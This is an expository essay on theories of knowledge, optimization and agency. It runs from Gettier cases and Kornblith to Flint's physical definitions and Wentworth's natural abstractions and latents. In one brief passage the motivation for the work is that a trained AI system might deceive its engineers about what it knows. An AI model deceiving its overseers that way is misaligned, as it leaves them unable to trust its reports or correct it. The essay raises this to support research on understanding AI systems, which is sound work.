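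Ordinary people don't agree with philosophers about every case, however. In 2014 David Colaço and colleagues found that people tended to say that someone in Henry's position does know. Experiments published by John Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw in 2015 may explain this. People usually denied knowledge if luck changed the explanation of why a belief was true, but were much more willing to attribute it if something merely threatened to make the belief false. This distinction is close to Sosa's. Given this pattern, we would expect people to deny that the robbed jay knew, but to allow that it would have known if the thief had come close and missed the hole.

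A large group of laboratories tested Turri and colleagues' first experiment again, with several thousand people in 19 countries and regions, and published the results in 2024. People were again more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases than in Gettier cases, although many attributed it in Gettier cases too.

### What would agreement show?

If nearly everyone made the same judgement about Bob, Jackson would have good evidence that they share a concept of knowledge that excludes this sort of luck. Since he thinks people's central judgements determine what they are talking about, he could conclude that a theory on which Bob knows is not a theory of knowledge. A cultural difference would have been less of a problem for him than it seems, because he could have said that the two groups used the same English word for different concepts.

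Agreement would support Bealer's claim that people's intuitions, unlike readings of tea leaves, mostly confirm one another. But it wouldn't show that intuitions are independent of experience, because people in every country have dealt with good and bad informants and have found things where they expected them.

Kornblith attributes such agreement to shared background beliefs, but those beliefs could be widespread because they are true. People everywhere benefit from noticing when someone was right by accident, so their agreement might be evidence that this kind of luck makes a real difference. But people everywhere also once believed that the sun moves around the earth. Even an innate belief could be a useful simplification rather than an accurate account of knowledge.

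Kornblith lets a good theory override intuitions, so the weight he should give people's judgements about Bob depends on how good his theory is. If ethologists had shown that reliably produced true belief explains more than apt belief does, he could reasonably say that most people are wrong about Bob and the jay. The animal studies haven't shown this, and the problem of choosing a type of process makes it harder to test. Until someone shows it, the near agreement about luck is a reason for Kornblith to take Sosa's condition seriously.

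## Can knowledge and optimization be defined as physical processes?

Kornblith starts with animals, such as plovers, which are plainly the sort of thing that might know where their nests are. Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, tried to start without assuming an obvious knower like an animal. In his series of posts *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), he imagines that someone shows us a closed physical system, points to one region of it, and says that knowledge is accumulating there. He asks what this would mean "at the level of physics".

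The system might be a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. We may know where every particle is, but nobody tells us which things are agents or how any of them stores information.

In the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint explains why he wanted to be able to recognise knowledge by examining a system's machinery. Engineers often build an AI system through a large automatic search for something that performs well, and they understand little about how the result works inside. It may have learned more than they expected. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might have learned a great deal about the people it cleans for. Engineers can't safely rely on asking a system what it knows, because it might deceive them.

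He also hoped that knowledge would help to explain what an agent is. A ball rolling downhill and a team building a house both end up in a predictable state, but only the team gets there by accumulating knowledge. A definition of knowledge that already assumed agents couldn't help explain them. Flint considered four definitions that don't assume agents, and rejected them all.

### Resemblance and mutual information

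Flint's simplest proposal is that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region increasingly resembles its surroundings. This works for a sheet of paper on which a sailor is drawing a coastline, but not for the same map in a computer's memory, where nothing has the shape of the coast. We could allow a code that translates between the memory and the coast, but if any code is allowed, we can find one that makes a pebble match the coast too.

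Mutual information is a way to measure a match without knowing the code. It depends on entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions we would need to ask to find out what state something is in. If H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of X and Y taken together, their mutual information is:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Suppose a camera films two lamps. Each lamp is equally likely to be on or off, regardless of the other, and the camera stores one bit for each. The entropies are:

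- lamps: 2 bits
- camera's memory: 2 bits
- lamps and memory together: 2 bits, because the lamps determine what is in the memory

The mutual information is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. If the camera had its lens cap on and stored random bits, the lamps and memory together would have an entropy of 4 bits, and the mutual information would be 0. A partly accurate memory gives a value between 0 and 2 bits. If the camera records a lamp wrongly 10% of the time, the stored bit carries about 0.53 bits of information about that lamp.

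To measure this, we would have to run the whole set-up many times with the lamps in different states. But we wouldn't need to know how the camera stores its data, because a camera that stored 0 for "on" would get the same score.

Now suppose someone locks the camera in a box, and nothing ever uses the recording. The mutual information is still 2 bits. Flint gives a more extreme example, a rock orbiting the earth. Light reflected from the earth changes the rock very slightly, so the rock gradually acquires an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, but Flint doesn't think it knows anything about them.

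One reader replied that the marks on the rock might be too jumbled to carry information about anything in particular. Suppose an electron ends up in one state if exactly one of our two lamps is on, and in another state otherwise. We can't learn anything about the left lamp from the electron unless we already know about the right one. The objection holds for single lamps, but the electron still carries one bit of information about the pair. Flint's definition compares a region with everything around it, so the rock still meets it.

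Another reader accepted that the rock has knowledge, since someone who examined it closely enough could learn about human affairs from it. Flint answered that he wanted to know what a machine can act on. He would be less concerned about a vacuum cleaner that had only recorded videos of people than about one that had worked out how people think, even if the videos contained all the data needed to work that out. He admitted that reserving the word "knowledge" for information that is ready for use might stretch its ordinary meaning.

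A third reader pointed out that the rock would receive different marks if it were moved by the width of a few atoms, whereas a ship moved that far would still produce the same map. This is a real physical difference, but a video recording is about as stable as a map, so this difference doesn't help with the camera in the box.

Mutual information also gives odd results for self-knowledge. Everything, even a rock, has perfect mutual information with itself. A computer that uses a microscope to work out its own circuit diagram seems to learn something about itself, but its mutual information with itself can't increase because it was already at the maximum.

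### Ignoring most of the physical detail

Flint next tried to exclude the rock by ignoring most of the physical detail. *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* defines a digital abstraction layer as a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that we can predict the system's next group from its current one. For example, the electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in countless ways, but the computer's next step depends only on whether each cell is "high" or "low". Most groupings don't allow such predictions.

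Under this proposal, knowledge is mutual information between the groups in one region and the detailed state of the whole system. This definition includes the contents of computer memories and genes, and Flint thought it excluded the stray marks on the rock.

But this definition attributes too much knowledge to recordings. Suppose a robot vacuum records whether the kitchen is occupied in each of the 168 hours of a week, then replaces the record with the summary that the kitchen is empty from nine to five on weekdays. Because the vacuum derived the summary from the record, the summary can't carry more information than the record did, about that week or any other, and it will usually carry less. By this definition, replacing the record can never increase the vacuum's knowledge, even though the vacuum can now plan when to clean.

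A reader also found a mathematical fault. The detailed state of the whole system determines which group each region is in, so the mutual information between the state and the groups is just the entropy of the groups. Flint agreed, and accepted that the proposal didn't solve the problem of self-knowledge. A worse consequence is that a blank memory chip that fills up with random errors would count as accumulating knowledge, because its entropy increases.

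### Knowledge that affects behaviour

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint considers what knowledge does instead of what it matches. In his example, a computer listens for a satellite so that it can send the satellite a single message. At first the computer has a reasonable chance of succeeding wherever the satellite is. As it narrows down the position, it becomes committed to one part of the sky and would fail if the satellite were somewhere else. Flint suggests measuring knowledge by how much something's success has come to depend on its environment being a particular way.

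He illustrates a test for this with go-karts. One kart uses a camera to plan its way round a right turn. Just as it enters the turn, we freeze the world and replace the right turn with a left one. Suppose the kart now takes 14 seconds, when it would have taken 10 if it had approached the left turn normally. A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects itself and carries on, so it takes 20 seconds either way. (The times are invented.) The swap slows the kart with the camera by 4 seconds and doesn't slow the simple kart, so only the kart with the camera had accumulated knowledge of the turn. Adding a video recorder to the simple kart doesn't change its result, so the test works in the case where mutual information failed.

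However, the test measures commitment, not truth. Suppose a decoy fools the computer into locking on to the wrong part of the sky. If we moved the computer to a different sky just before it transmitted, it would do worse than if it had been there from the start. By Flint's test it has accumulated knowledge, but Kornblith and most other philosophers would say that it doesn't know where the satellite is. Flint says that if we design such a system well, its commitments will match the truth, but the test doesn't require them to.

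Flint rejects the definition for another reason. Suppose a ship's crew make an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Nobody's actions depended on the map, so it isn't knowledge under the definition. Flint thinks it "would be strange to deny that this map constitutes knowledge".

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Flint's post, thinks we call the map knowledge because we expect there to be people who can read maps. If he is right, we need to know who might read the map as well as what is in the region that contains it. John Wentworth suggested treating a lack of information as a limit on choice. A medieval smith would like to treat different kinds of iron differently, but if he can't tell them apart, he has to treat them all alike. A piece of paper that says which kind he has removes this limit. We could say the same about the map, which would have let a navigator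 steer differently along different coasts, although none ever used it.

### Knowledge for someone who can use it

Another reader proposed defining knowledge relative to an agent. A map contains knowledge of a coast for a helmsman to the extent that he can adjust his steering to the coast by looking only at the map. To avoid taking agents for granted, the reader restated this in terms of where the ship ends up. Suppose the helmsman is trying to reach a village, and we count how many of 100 starting positions he could reach it from:

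| What the helmsman can see | Starting positions from which he succeeds |
|---|---|
| Neither map nor coast | 40 |
| Coast only | 88 |
| Map only | 90 |
| Map and coast | 92 |

With these invented numbers, the map helps him a great deal. Seeing the coast as well adds almost nothing, though it would have helped a lot if he had no map. So the map gives him what he would otherwise have learned by looking at the coast. Under the proposal, ten thousand hours of video taken from ships would also contain some knowledge for him, but less than the map, because he would have to watch it and work out the shape of the coast before he could use it to steer.

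This definition is harder to apply to a map that nobody is using. The reader suggested that such a map contains knowledge for the helmsman if a small change, such as bringing it aboard, would lead him to use it. But if he is sailing on the other side of the world, we would also have to change where he wants to go, and if we allow large enough changes to the helmsman, almost anything will contain knowledge for him. The reader didn't find a way round this problem.

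The proposal also makes knowledge depend on what counts as an agent. In another comment, Flint endorses the view that there is "no fact of the matter" about whether something really is an agent. He draws this from Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which is the practice of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. If so, whether a map contains knowledge may also depend partly on how we describe things.

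When a reader argued that particles represent something only within a way of interpreting them, Flint was reluctant to accept this about knowledge. He asked whether there is no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe. There surely is a difference, but Flint described the artefact as one that any intelligent species could decode, so his description still refers to possible interpreters.

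### Optimizing systems

Flint had already tried to define optimization without mentioning agents. His essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

A ball in a bowl is an optimizing system, like Flint's example of a ball in a valley. The ball ends up at the bottom wherever it starts inside the bowl. If we push it while it is rolling, it still ends up there, unless we push it over the rim.

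A tree is also an optimizing system. Flint imagines a sealed cube of space, 100 metres on each side, containing soil, air and one tree. The basin contains every arrangement of the atoms that includes a living tree or a seed that can grow, and the target states are those in which the tree has reached its full size. Full-grown trees come in many shapes, but they make up a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the atoms. If we cut off a branch, the tree keeps growing, and Flint says it would sprout a new trunk if we cut through the old one.

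Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because if we move one of them, they come to rest in different places. A satellite is not one either, because it does not tend to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

The definition includes balls and trees, which few people would call agents, because it depends only on where a system ends up and what happens when something disturbs it. The system doesn't need beliefs, plans, or a separate part that does the optimizing. We can distinguish a robot from the vase it is moving, but no part of a tree optimizes the rest.

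Flint intended this result, since he thinks that agents are only some of the optimizing systems and that systems can optimize to different degrees. If we give a robot the task of getting the ball to the bottom of the valley, it can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it, so the system can cope with more kinds of disturbance. We could also send the ball to a different place by changing a few bits in the robot's memory, whereas without the robot we would have to reshape the valley. Flint suggests that this ease of changing the target may be close to what we mean by agency.

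A review published with *The ground of optimization* objects that what Flint defined already has a name in dynamical systems theory, the study of how systems change over time. It is called an attractor. The reviewer thinks Flint leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If we ignore this, the reviewer says, we will have to put pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as dangerous AI.

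Dovetail, a research group that studies agents and optimization, also distinguishes agents, which are "trying" to bring something about, from a ball rolling into a valley. *Defining optimization* describes simple attractors as a boring kind of optimization that most proposed definitions include, even though people usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive.

### The return of the counterexample

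Flint wants to investigate knowledge as a phenomenon, and after reading some of the philosophical literature, he complains that philosophers are fixated on the meanings of words like "know" and "believe". Kornblith makes much the same complaint, though Flint doesn't mention him. Flint also asks whether knowledge is real or only "a fuzzy intermediate quantity" that some intelligent systems have and others lack, which is similar to asking whether it is a natural kind.

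Yet Flint, like the philosophers who wrote after Gettier, proposes a definition, describes a case it gets wrong, and tries another. Work on optimization has followed the same pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, defined optimization as a process that brings about an outcome that an agent prefers and that would be very unlikely to happen by itself. Daniel Filan objected that a definition like this might count a person's liver as an optimizer of her bank balance, since she couldn't earn money without it. He also pointed out that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps water molecules in a small set of positions.

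Flint offered his own definition partly to deal with these cases, but his readers raised new ones. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one step seems to be optimizing, but it doesn't move gradually towards a target. A black hole that draws in the stars around it does fit the definition. Flint accepted that, and said he didn't yet have a very good definition of agency.

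Kornblith's rule that a theory can ignore physically impossible cases doesn't help here, because rocks, video recorders, sinking ships, bottle caps and livers all exist.

Some of Flint's cases are better evidence than others. The vacuum that has summarised its record can plan its cleaning, while one that has only stored the record can't yet do so. We can check this difference without asking whether "knowledge" is the right word. The case of the sunken map depends much more on how people ordinarily use the word. Flint's practical reason for counting unused knowledge is that he would worry about a vacuum that had built a model of human psychology, even if it never acted on it. But that vacuum is worrying because it might act on the model later, and nobody will ever use a map at the bottom of the sea. If the aim is to detect danger, a definition can leave the map out, as Carnap's method of explication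 would allow. Flint says that he wants to stay focused on practical goals to avoid "an endless maze of philosophical examples and counter-examples".

Kornblith claims to have a working science that already uses the category of knowledge, but Flint doesn't have one. If a definition implied that plovers don't know where their nests are, ethologists could say which explanations of the birds' behaviour we would have to give up. Physicists don't explain anything by saying that knowledge has accumulated in a region. So when a definition implies that a rock knows about human affairs, Flint can object that this seems wrong or doesn't suit his purposes, but he can't point to an explanation that we would have to give up if we accepted the definition.

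Flint and Kornblith start with different samples of knowledge. Flint says, for example, that natural selection accumulates knowledge in genes, whereas Kornblith says knowledge requires beliefs, which genes don't have. Physics gives us no reason to prefer one set of samples to the other.

However, Kornblith's advantage is smaller than it looks, because a working science can rule out some definitions of knowledge and still leave several. Ethologists may need only truth and reliability in their explanations, and they haven't settled whether the robbed jay knew that there was food beside the post.

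Flint is in a better position with optimization, because mathematicians and physicists do use attractors to explain and predict things. People can also be wrong about a particular attractor and find out. One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess x, works out the slope of (x² − 2)² there, moves the guess a small step downhill, and repeats. If someone changes the guess while the program is running, the program moves it back towards the answer. Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, but with the step size he gives, a first guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a first guess of 30 produces larger and larger numbers that never settle. We find this out by running the program or doing the algebra, without consulting our intuitions about the word "optimize".

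But the science of attractors gives us no reason to separate agents from balls that settle at the bottom of bowls. Its category is real and useful, but too broad for someone who wants to know which machines might be dangerous. To narrow it, researchers would have to show that agents share some further property, perhaps a pattern that many different learners would pick out, or find a test that distinguishes agents in trained networks.

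## Are agents and optimizers natural categories?

A ball in a bowl and a plover defending her eggs are both optimizing systems by Flint's definition. Someone who wants a narrower category has to decide what to exclude, and it would help if the world already contained a natural division. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks it often does. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that physical systems have short summaries that many different learners would arrive at because of how those systems work. The temperature of a gas, for example, leaves out nearly everything about the individual molecules, but a person, an alien and a machine would all need it to predict how the gas will behave a minute later.

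If "agent" is natural in this sense, researchers could study agents much as Kornblith wants epistemologists to study knowledge, without settling on a definition first.

### The world, learners and human concepts

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's introduction to his research project, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability is a claim about the world. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away. To predict where a sled will end up, for example, we need its speed but not the motion of each atom in it.
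- Convergence is a claim about learners. A wide variety of them will find and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility is a claim about our concepts. The summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language.

Wentworth treats convergence as something to prove mathematically and the other two claims as empirical. One claim could fail while another holds. The world might have good summaries that learners with different senses or goals don't share. Or learners might share the concept of temperature, while many human concepts, such as "weed", don't correspond to any shared summary.

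People with different goals may not converge on the same summaries. Pressure and temperature are useful to people who care about engines and weather, but someone might care only about where one particular molecule goes. The usual reply is that she would need the same summaries, because collisions soon scramble the molecule's path. Its exact position now is almost no help in predicting its position much later, so the best she can do is use the volume, temperature and pressure of the gas.

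The hypothesis would also help with the problem of the gold ring, which is a sample of gold, of metal and of jewellery. Children learn many words from a handful of examples, although any handful fits countless categories. If they already group things much as their parents do, they can tell from a few examples which group a word stands for.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give an exact version of the idea. A latent variable is something that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose we have a coin and no idea of its bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, so we treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. We flip it 1,000 times and get 612 heads, then flip it another 1,000 times and get 598. The two batches are the parts, X₁ and X₂, and the bias is our candidate for the latent, Λ. A natural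 latent has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent given the latent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone nearly determines the latent, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero.

H(Λ | X₁) is the entropy of the latent that remains once we know the first part.

The coin's bias meets the mediation condition exactly. If we don't know the bias and see 612 heads in the first batch, we expect about as many in the second. If we learn that the bias is 60%, we expect 600 heads in the second batch, whatever happened in the first.

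Redundancy is harder because we can't learn the exact bias from either batch, so we have to round it. If the coin is not far from fair, an estimate of the bias from 1,000 flips has a standard deviation of about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. Our two estimates, 61.2% and 59.8%, differ by 1.4 points. If the bias is 60% and we round to the nearest ten points, either batch will almost always give 60%, but if we round to the nearest single point, the two batches will usually disagree.

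More rounding improves redundancy but worsens mediation. A coin whose bias rounds to 60% might really land heads 56% or 64% of the time, so even if we know the rounded bias, the first batch would still help us predict the second.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate an extreme case, in which we keep only whether most of the flips in the first batch were heads. Someone who had seen only the second batch would have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about three percentage points of 50%. This summary does very well on redundancy but badly on mediation, because it leaves out how strongly the coin favours one side.

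With a million flips in each batch, the standard deviation would fall to 0.05 percentage points and we could round much more finely. Even a small portion of gas contains far more molecules than that, so temperature is close to an ideal case. Any portion of a gas in equilibrium gives almost exactly the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the details of one portion by examining a distant one.

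### Translating one learner's concepts into another's

Two learners can make exactly the same predictions with quite different internal models, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell associate with Quine. They ask when one learner, Alice, can be sure that her latent is a function of the latent used by another learner, Bob. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can in principle work out hers. Their theorem has three assumptions:

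- Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts.
- They give the same probabilities to everything that might happen in those parts.
- Each learner's latent makes the parts independent.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if her own latent is natural.

The two parts are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must include whatever the parts have in common. Alice can recover her latent from either part alone, so it is something the parts have in common. Bob's latent therefore determines hers, which is why a natural latent is enough.

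The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob might use a clumsy latent, such as a complete record of the first batch of flips. The theorem allows this, since once we have the record, the first batch gives no further information about the second. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's record, she can work it out from the first batch alone. Bob could have recorded the second batch instead, so she must also be able to work it out from that batch alone, as the redundancy condition requires.

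Bob can calculate Alice's rounded bias from his record of a thousand flips, but she can't reconstruct the flips from one percentage. If both latents are natural, Alice and Bob can translate in both directions. These results hold approximately if the latents meet the conditions approximately.

The theorem does not prove the natural abstraction hypothesis, because some systems have no useful natural latent. For example, if each batch had only ten flips, the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The batches would still be correlated, but neither would come close to determining what they had in common. It is also an open question whether real learners use natural latents where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, but no proof, that learners with limited capacity often will, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the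 parts are related.

### Do trained networks agree?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They found that more capable networks represented data more similarly, even when some were trained on images and others on text.

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation. An item's nearest neighbours are the items whose lists are most similar to its own. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs with captions. We find the ten nearest neighbours of a beach photograph in a vision network, and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language network. If three of the ten match, that item scores 30%, whereas chance would give about 1%. We average the scores over all the items. Much of the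 evidence for the hypothesis came from scores of this kind.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies the hypothesis to people by treating brain activity as another projection of the same underlying reality. If that is right, whatever makes networks' representations more similar to one another, such as greater size or competence, should also make them more similar to those in human brains.

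*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise the similarity scores. Width matters partly because random points in a space with thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two large networks can have similar patterns of distances even if they have learned nothing in common. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and keep the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the best score will be higher by chance.

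To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer matched, and measured how much similarity remained. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose two small networks score 0.30 before shuffling and 0.10 after, while two large ones score 0.60 before and 0.41 after. The raw score is twice as high for the large networks, but the part that chance can't explain falls slightly, from 0.20 to 0.19.

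Something like this happened to the global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) lists three whose upward trend largely disappeared after the correction, and three neighbour-based measures whose trend remained. Networks became more similar in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. Two networks might both place a lynx and a tiger next to a cat, but differ in how much closer the lynx is. Gröger and colleagues concluded that only these local relationships are converging.

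Shi, Han and colleagues think this conclusion is premature (*From Plato to Aristotle*, October 2026). They show that applying the correction to the best score over all layers can itself remove the trend in a global measure, so global convergence remains an open question. They also point out that Huh and colleagues claimed a very strong kind of agreement when they had evidence only of a very weak kind, since networks can share neighbours without sharing much else.

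Even if the networks' representations converged strongly, the reason might be that their training data was similar. They learned from photographs, captions and other material that people produced, mostly about things people find interesting. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from the agreement, and recommends asking what a system uses its representations to do. It is also hard to tell what a representation represents. If two networks both group huskies with wolves, they may share a poor concept of a wolf or a good concept of a wolf-like animal, and a similarity score can't distinguish the two.

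These scores are also averages over many items, so they can rise without the networks agreeing about any particular category. Two networks could agree about beaches and cats but share nothing that corresponds to "agent".

### The 2023 critique

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's programme in 2023. They found the general idea plausible but thought important parts of the theory were missing.

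One objection was that the theory measures how much information a summary contains, but not how hard that information is to extract. Some scrambling functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a scrambled message can contain the same information as the original even though nobody can read it. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap. It remains in the 2025 theorem, which guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's but doesn't limit how long the calculation would take.

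They also objected that the results depend on how we divide a system into parts. For example, if two particles on a line are always on the same side of its midpoint, each particle's position tells us which side both are on. If we instead describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do, that shared information can disappear. Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours some divisions, since things mostly affect what is near them. One of the critics answered that the centre of mass seems a perfectly reasonable variable. The 2025 theorem avoids the dispute by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree about the parts.

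The later work better answers a third objection, which is that many of the early results concerned infinite distances, while most useful summaries matter only within a limited range. For example, how fast a gear is turning matters to someone standing beside it but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem allows for small errors, so it applies to finite systems like the two batches of flips.

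One attempt to extend the theory relied for a while on an invalid proof. Wentworth and Lorell had also worked with stochastic natural latents. Under this weaker definition, neither part has to determine the latent, but someone who knows one part must learn nothing more about the latent from the other. The post that introduced their 2025 paper, also called *Natural Latents*, explains that the stricter, deterministic kind gives cleaner guarantees. It also reports a proof that wherever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one does too. That proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step. The translation theorem doesn't depend on that proof.

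In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, which he produced with the help of AI systems and checked by computer. It shows that the errors of the best deterministic latent add up to at most 1,771 times those of the stochastic one. This guarantee is weak, because if the stochastic errors total 0.01 bits, the deterministic ones could total 17.7 bits, far more than all the information in most of the examples above. Other people soon reduced the multiplier to 96, which lowers that bound to 0.96 bits, and Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2.

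Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that nobody had run a major experiment, although Wentworth had always said the hypothesis needed empirical tests. He replied that he had made some simple checks on small networks. Wentworth and Lorell now cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that networks converge, so the dispute about those measurements matters to them. Abstractability also requires that most physical systems have small summaries, but no one has yet proved that they do. Wentworth conceded in 2023 that he had been too confident about this.

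### Categories that become natural

Flint has pointed out in a comment that a category can come to look natural through a feedback loop, as optimizing systems form around it. Once people start classifying things in a certain way, they act on the classification and change the world. Later observers then see a world that fits the classification better, and build more systems around it.

Weeds, for example, needn't have anything in common, but if farmers everywhere spray the plants they call weeds with the same chemical, the survivors will tend to resist it. A botanist who arrives a century later might find that weeds share a biochemical trait and conclude that people had noticed a real kind from the start.

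Something similar can happen without anyone classifying anything. If only one tree were left in the universe, most of its DNA would not help us predict anything far away. But there are billions of trees with similar DNA, so learning about one helps us predict the others. Whether an abstraction is natural can therefore depend on what the world happens to contain.

A category with this sort of history may still be real. Breeders shaped much of what dogs are today, and biologists can still study them. But Flint's point weakens convergence as evidence that a category like "agent" is real. Companies now build many AI systems to a similar pattern and call them agents, and networks learn from text by people who already divide the world into agents and everything else. If future networks all use this category, that may be because we taught it to them and filled the world with examples.

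### What would make "agent" natural?

Wentworth and Lorell's theory gives some support to part of Flint's account of optimization. They consider systems in which one feature almost certainly stays the same over a long period while everything else gets mixed up. Such a feature should be an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states.

Suppose we put a ball in one of two bowls and keep shaking them gently. After a few minutes, the ball's position within its bowl no longer depends on where it started, but the ball is still in the same bowl. The bowl it is in meets both conditions for a natural latent. We can tell which bowl it is from either the starting position or the later one, and once we know the bowl, the starting position doesn't help us predict the later one. In Flint's terms, each bowl is a basin of attraction, so the basin that a system is in can be a natural latent.

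However, this result is about a particular system. We can use it to decide which variable to track if we have two bowls, but not whether balls, trees and plovers belong in one category.

We can't test whether a category is natural just by treating its members like coin flips and comparing, say, one batch of 1,000 wolves with another, because an arbitrary collection would also pass. If a warehouse holds shoes, toy ships and sealing wax, two random batches of 1,000 objects will contain nearly the same proportions of each. The warehouse's overall contents are then an approximate natural latent over the two batches, although nobody would call them a kind.

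A better test starts with a mixture of animals and compares different features of each one, such as its skull and its DNA. A zoologist can tell from either whether the animal is a wolf, so being a wolf meets the redundancy condition. It meets the mediation condition less well. Wolves with large skulls tend to have genes for large bodies, so when we know that an animal is a wolf, we can still learn something about its DNA from its skull. We would have to add the animal's size, and probably its sex and ancestry, to get a good natural latent.

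To test whether agents are a natural category, we could compare the behaviour of bacteria, plovers, thermostats, companies and chess programs with their inner workings. "Agent" would count as a natural category if we could recognise agents from either their behaviour or their inner workings, and if the label explained most of what the two had in common.

| Candidate | Parts | Does each part nearly determine it? | Are the parts independent once we know it? |
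|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Distant portions of a gas | Yes | Very nearly |
| Bias of a coin | Two batches of 1,000 flips | To within about 1.6 points | Yes |
| Being a wolf | An animal's skull and DNA | Yes | Only partly |
| Being an agent | A system's behaviour and inner workings | Unknown | Unknown |

The bacterium *E. coli* shows why the last row is hard to fill in. It swims towards sugar, and biologists describe it as sensing its surroundings and looking for food. But they can't work out its goals or its picture of the world from its low-level chemistry, as Wentworth explains in the podcast interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022). So even for one of the best-understood organisms, biologists can't yet say that its internal workings, considered apart from its behaviour, show it to be an agent.

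"Agent" may also be the wrong sort of concept for this theory. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought it plausible that agency is a natural abstraction, but noted that it seems closer to mathematical concepts, which the theory doesn't directly cover. One reader of their review gave the number three as an example. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three things, but we can't find that out by examining the rug. Three is as natural a concept as any, so a concept can fail the redundancy test without being arbitrary. Agency might similarly be a way that parts fit together.

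*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* gives what it calls a speculative argument that agents are a natural category. It starts from the fact that simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour, so learners save effort by building high-level models, whose objects call for quite different strategies from low-level ones. This is a good reason to expect learners to have concepts such as "tree" and "market", but a further argument is needed to show that they will have a single concept covering bacteria, plovers and companies.

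The lack of a clear boundary, which sceptics about agency often point to, doesn't settle whether agency is a natural category, because the boundary between wolves and dogs isn't clear either. A more serious objection is that judging whether a system has agency requires an arbitrary choice of standard, for example for what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Some arbitrariness is harmless. We have to choose how finely to round a coin's bias, but coins that land heads 20% and 80% of the time differ however we round. The objection would succeed if equally reasonable standards sorted systems into quite different groups. For example, a ball in a bowl belongs with a plover if the standard is returning to a target after a disturbance, but not if the standard is learning about its surroundings.

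### Natural latents and property clusters

Boyd's account of natural kinds is looser than Wentworth and Lorell's in some ways and stricter in others. In a homeostatic property cluster, no single property has to reveal the kind. Having four legs, for example, is weak evidence that an animal is a wolf. Boyd also doesn't require the properties to be independent once we know the kind, so it doesn't matter that wolves with large skulls tend to have large bodies.

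But Boyd requires something in the world that keeps the properties together, such as interbreeding, whereas a natural latent requires only the right pattern of probabilities. If someone printed two copies of a page of random numbers, the numbers would be a perfect natural latent over the two copies. We could infer nothing else from them, though, and a page of random numbers isn't a kind of thing that anyone could investigate.

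The two accounts therefore support different conclusions about agents. If agency is a natural latent, we could expect other learners who meet the theorem's assumptions to be able to recover our concept from theirs. If it is a property cluster, we could expect what we learn about some agents to apply to others, and a cause would explain why. That cause might be natural selection for animals and training for neural networks, but these are different processes, and we would have to show that they keep the same properties together. Kornblith has to show the same for the processes behind sight, sonar and smell.

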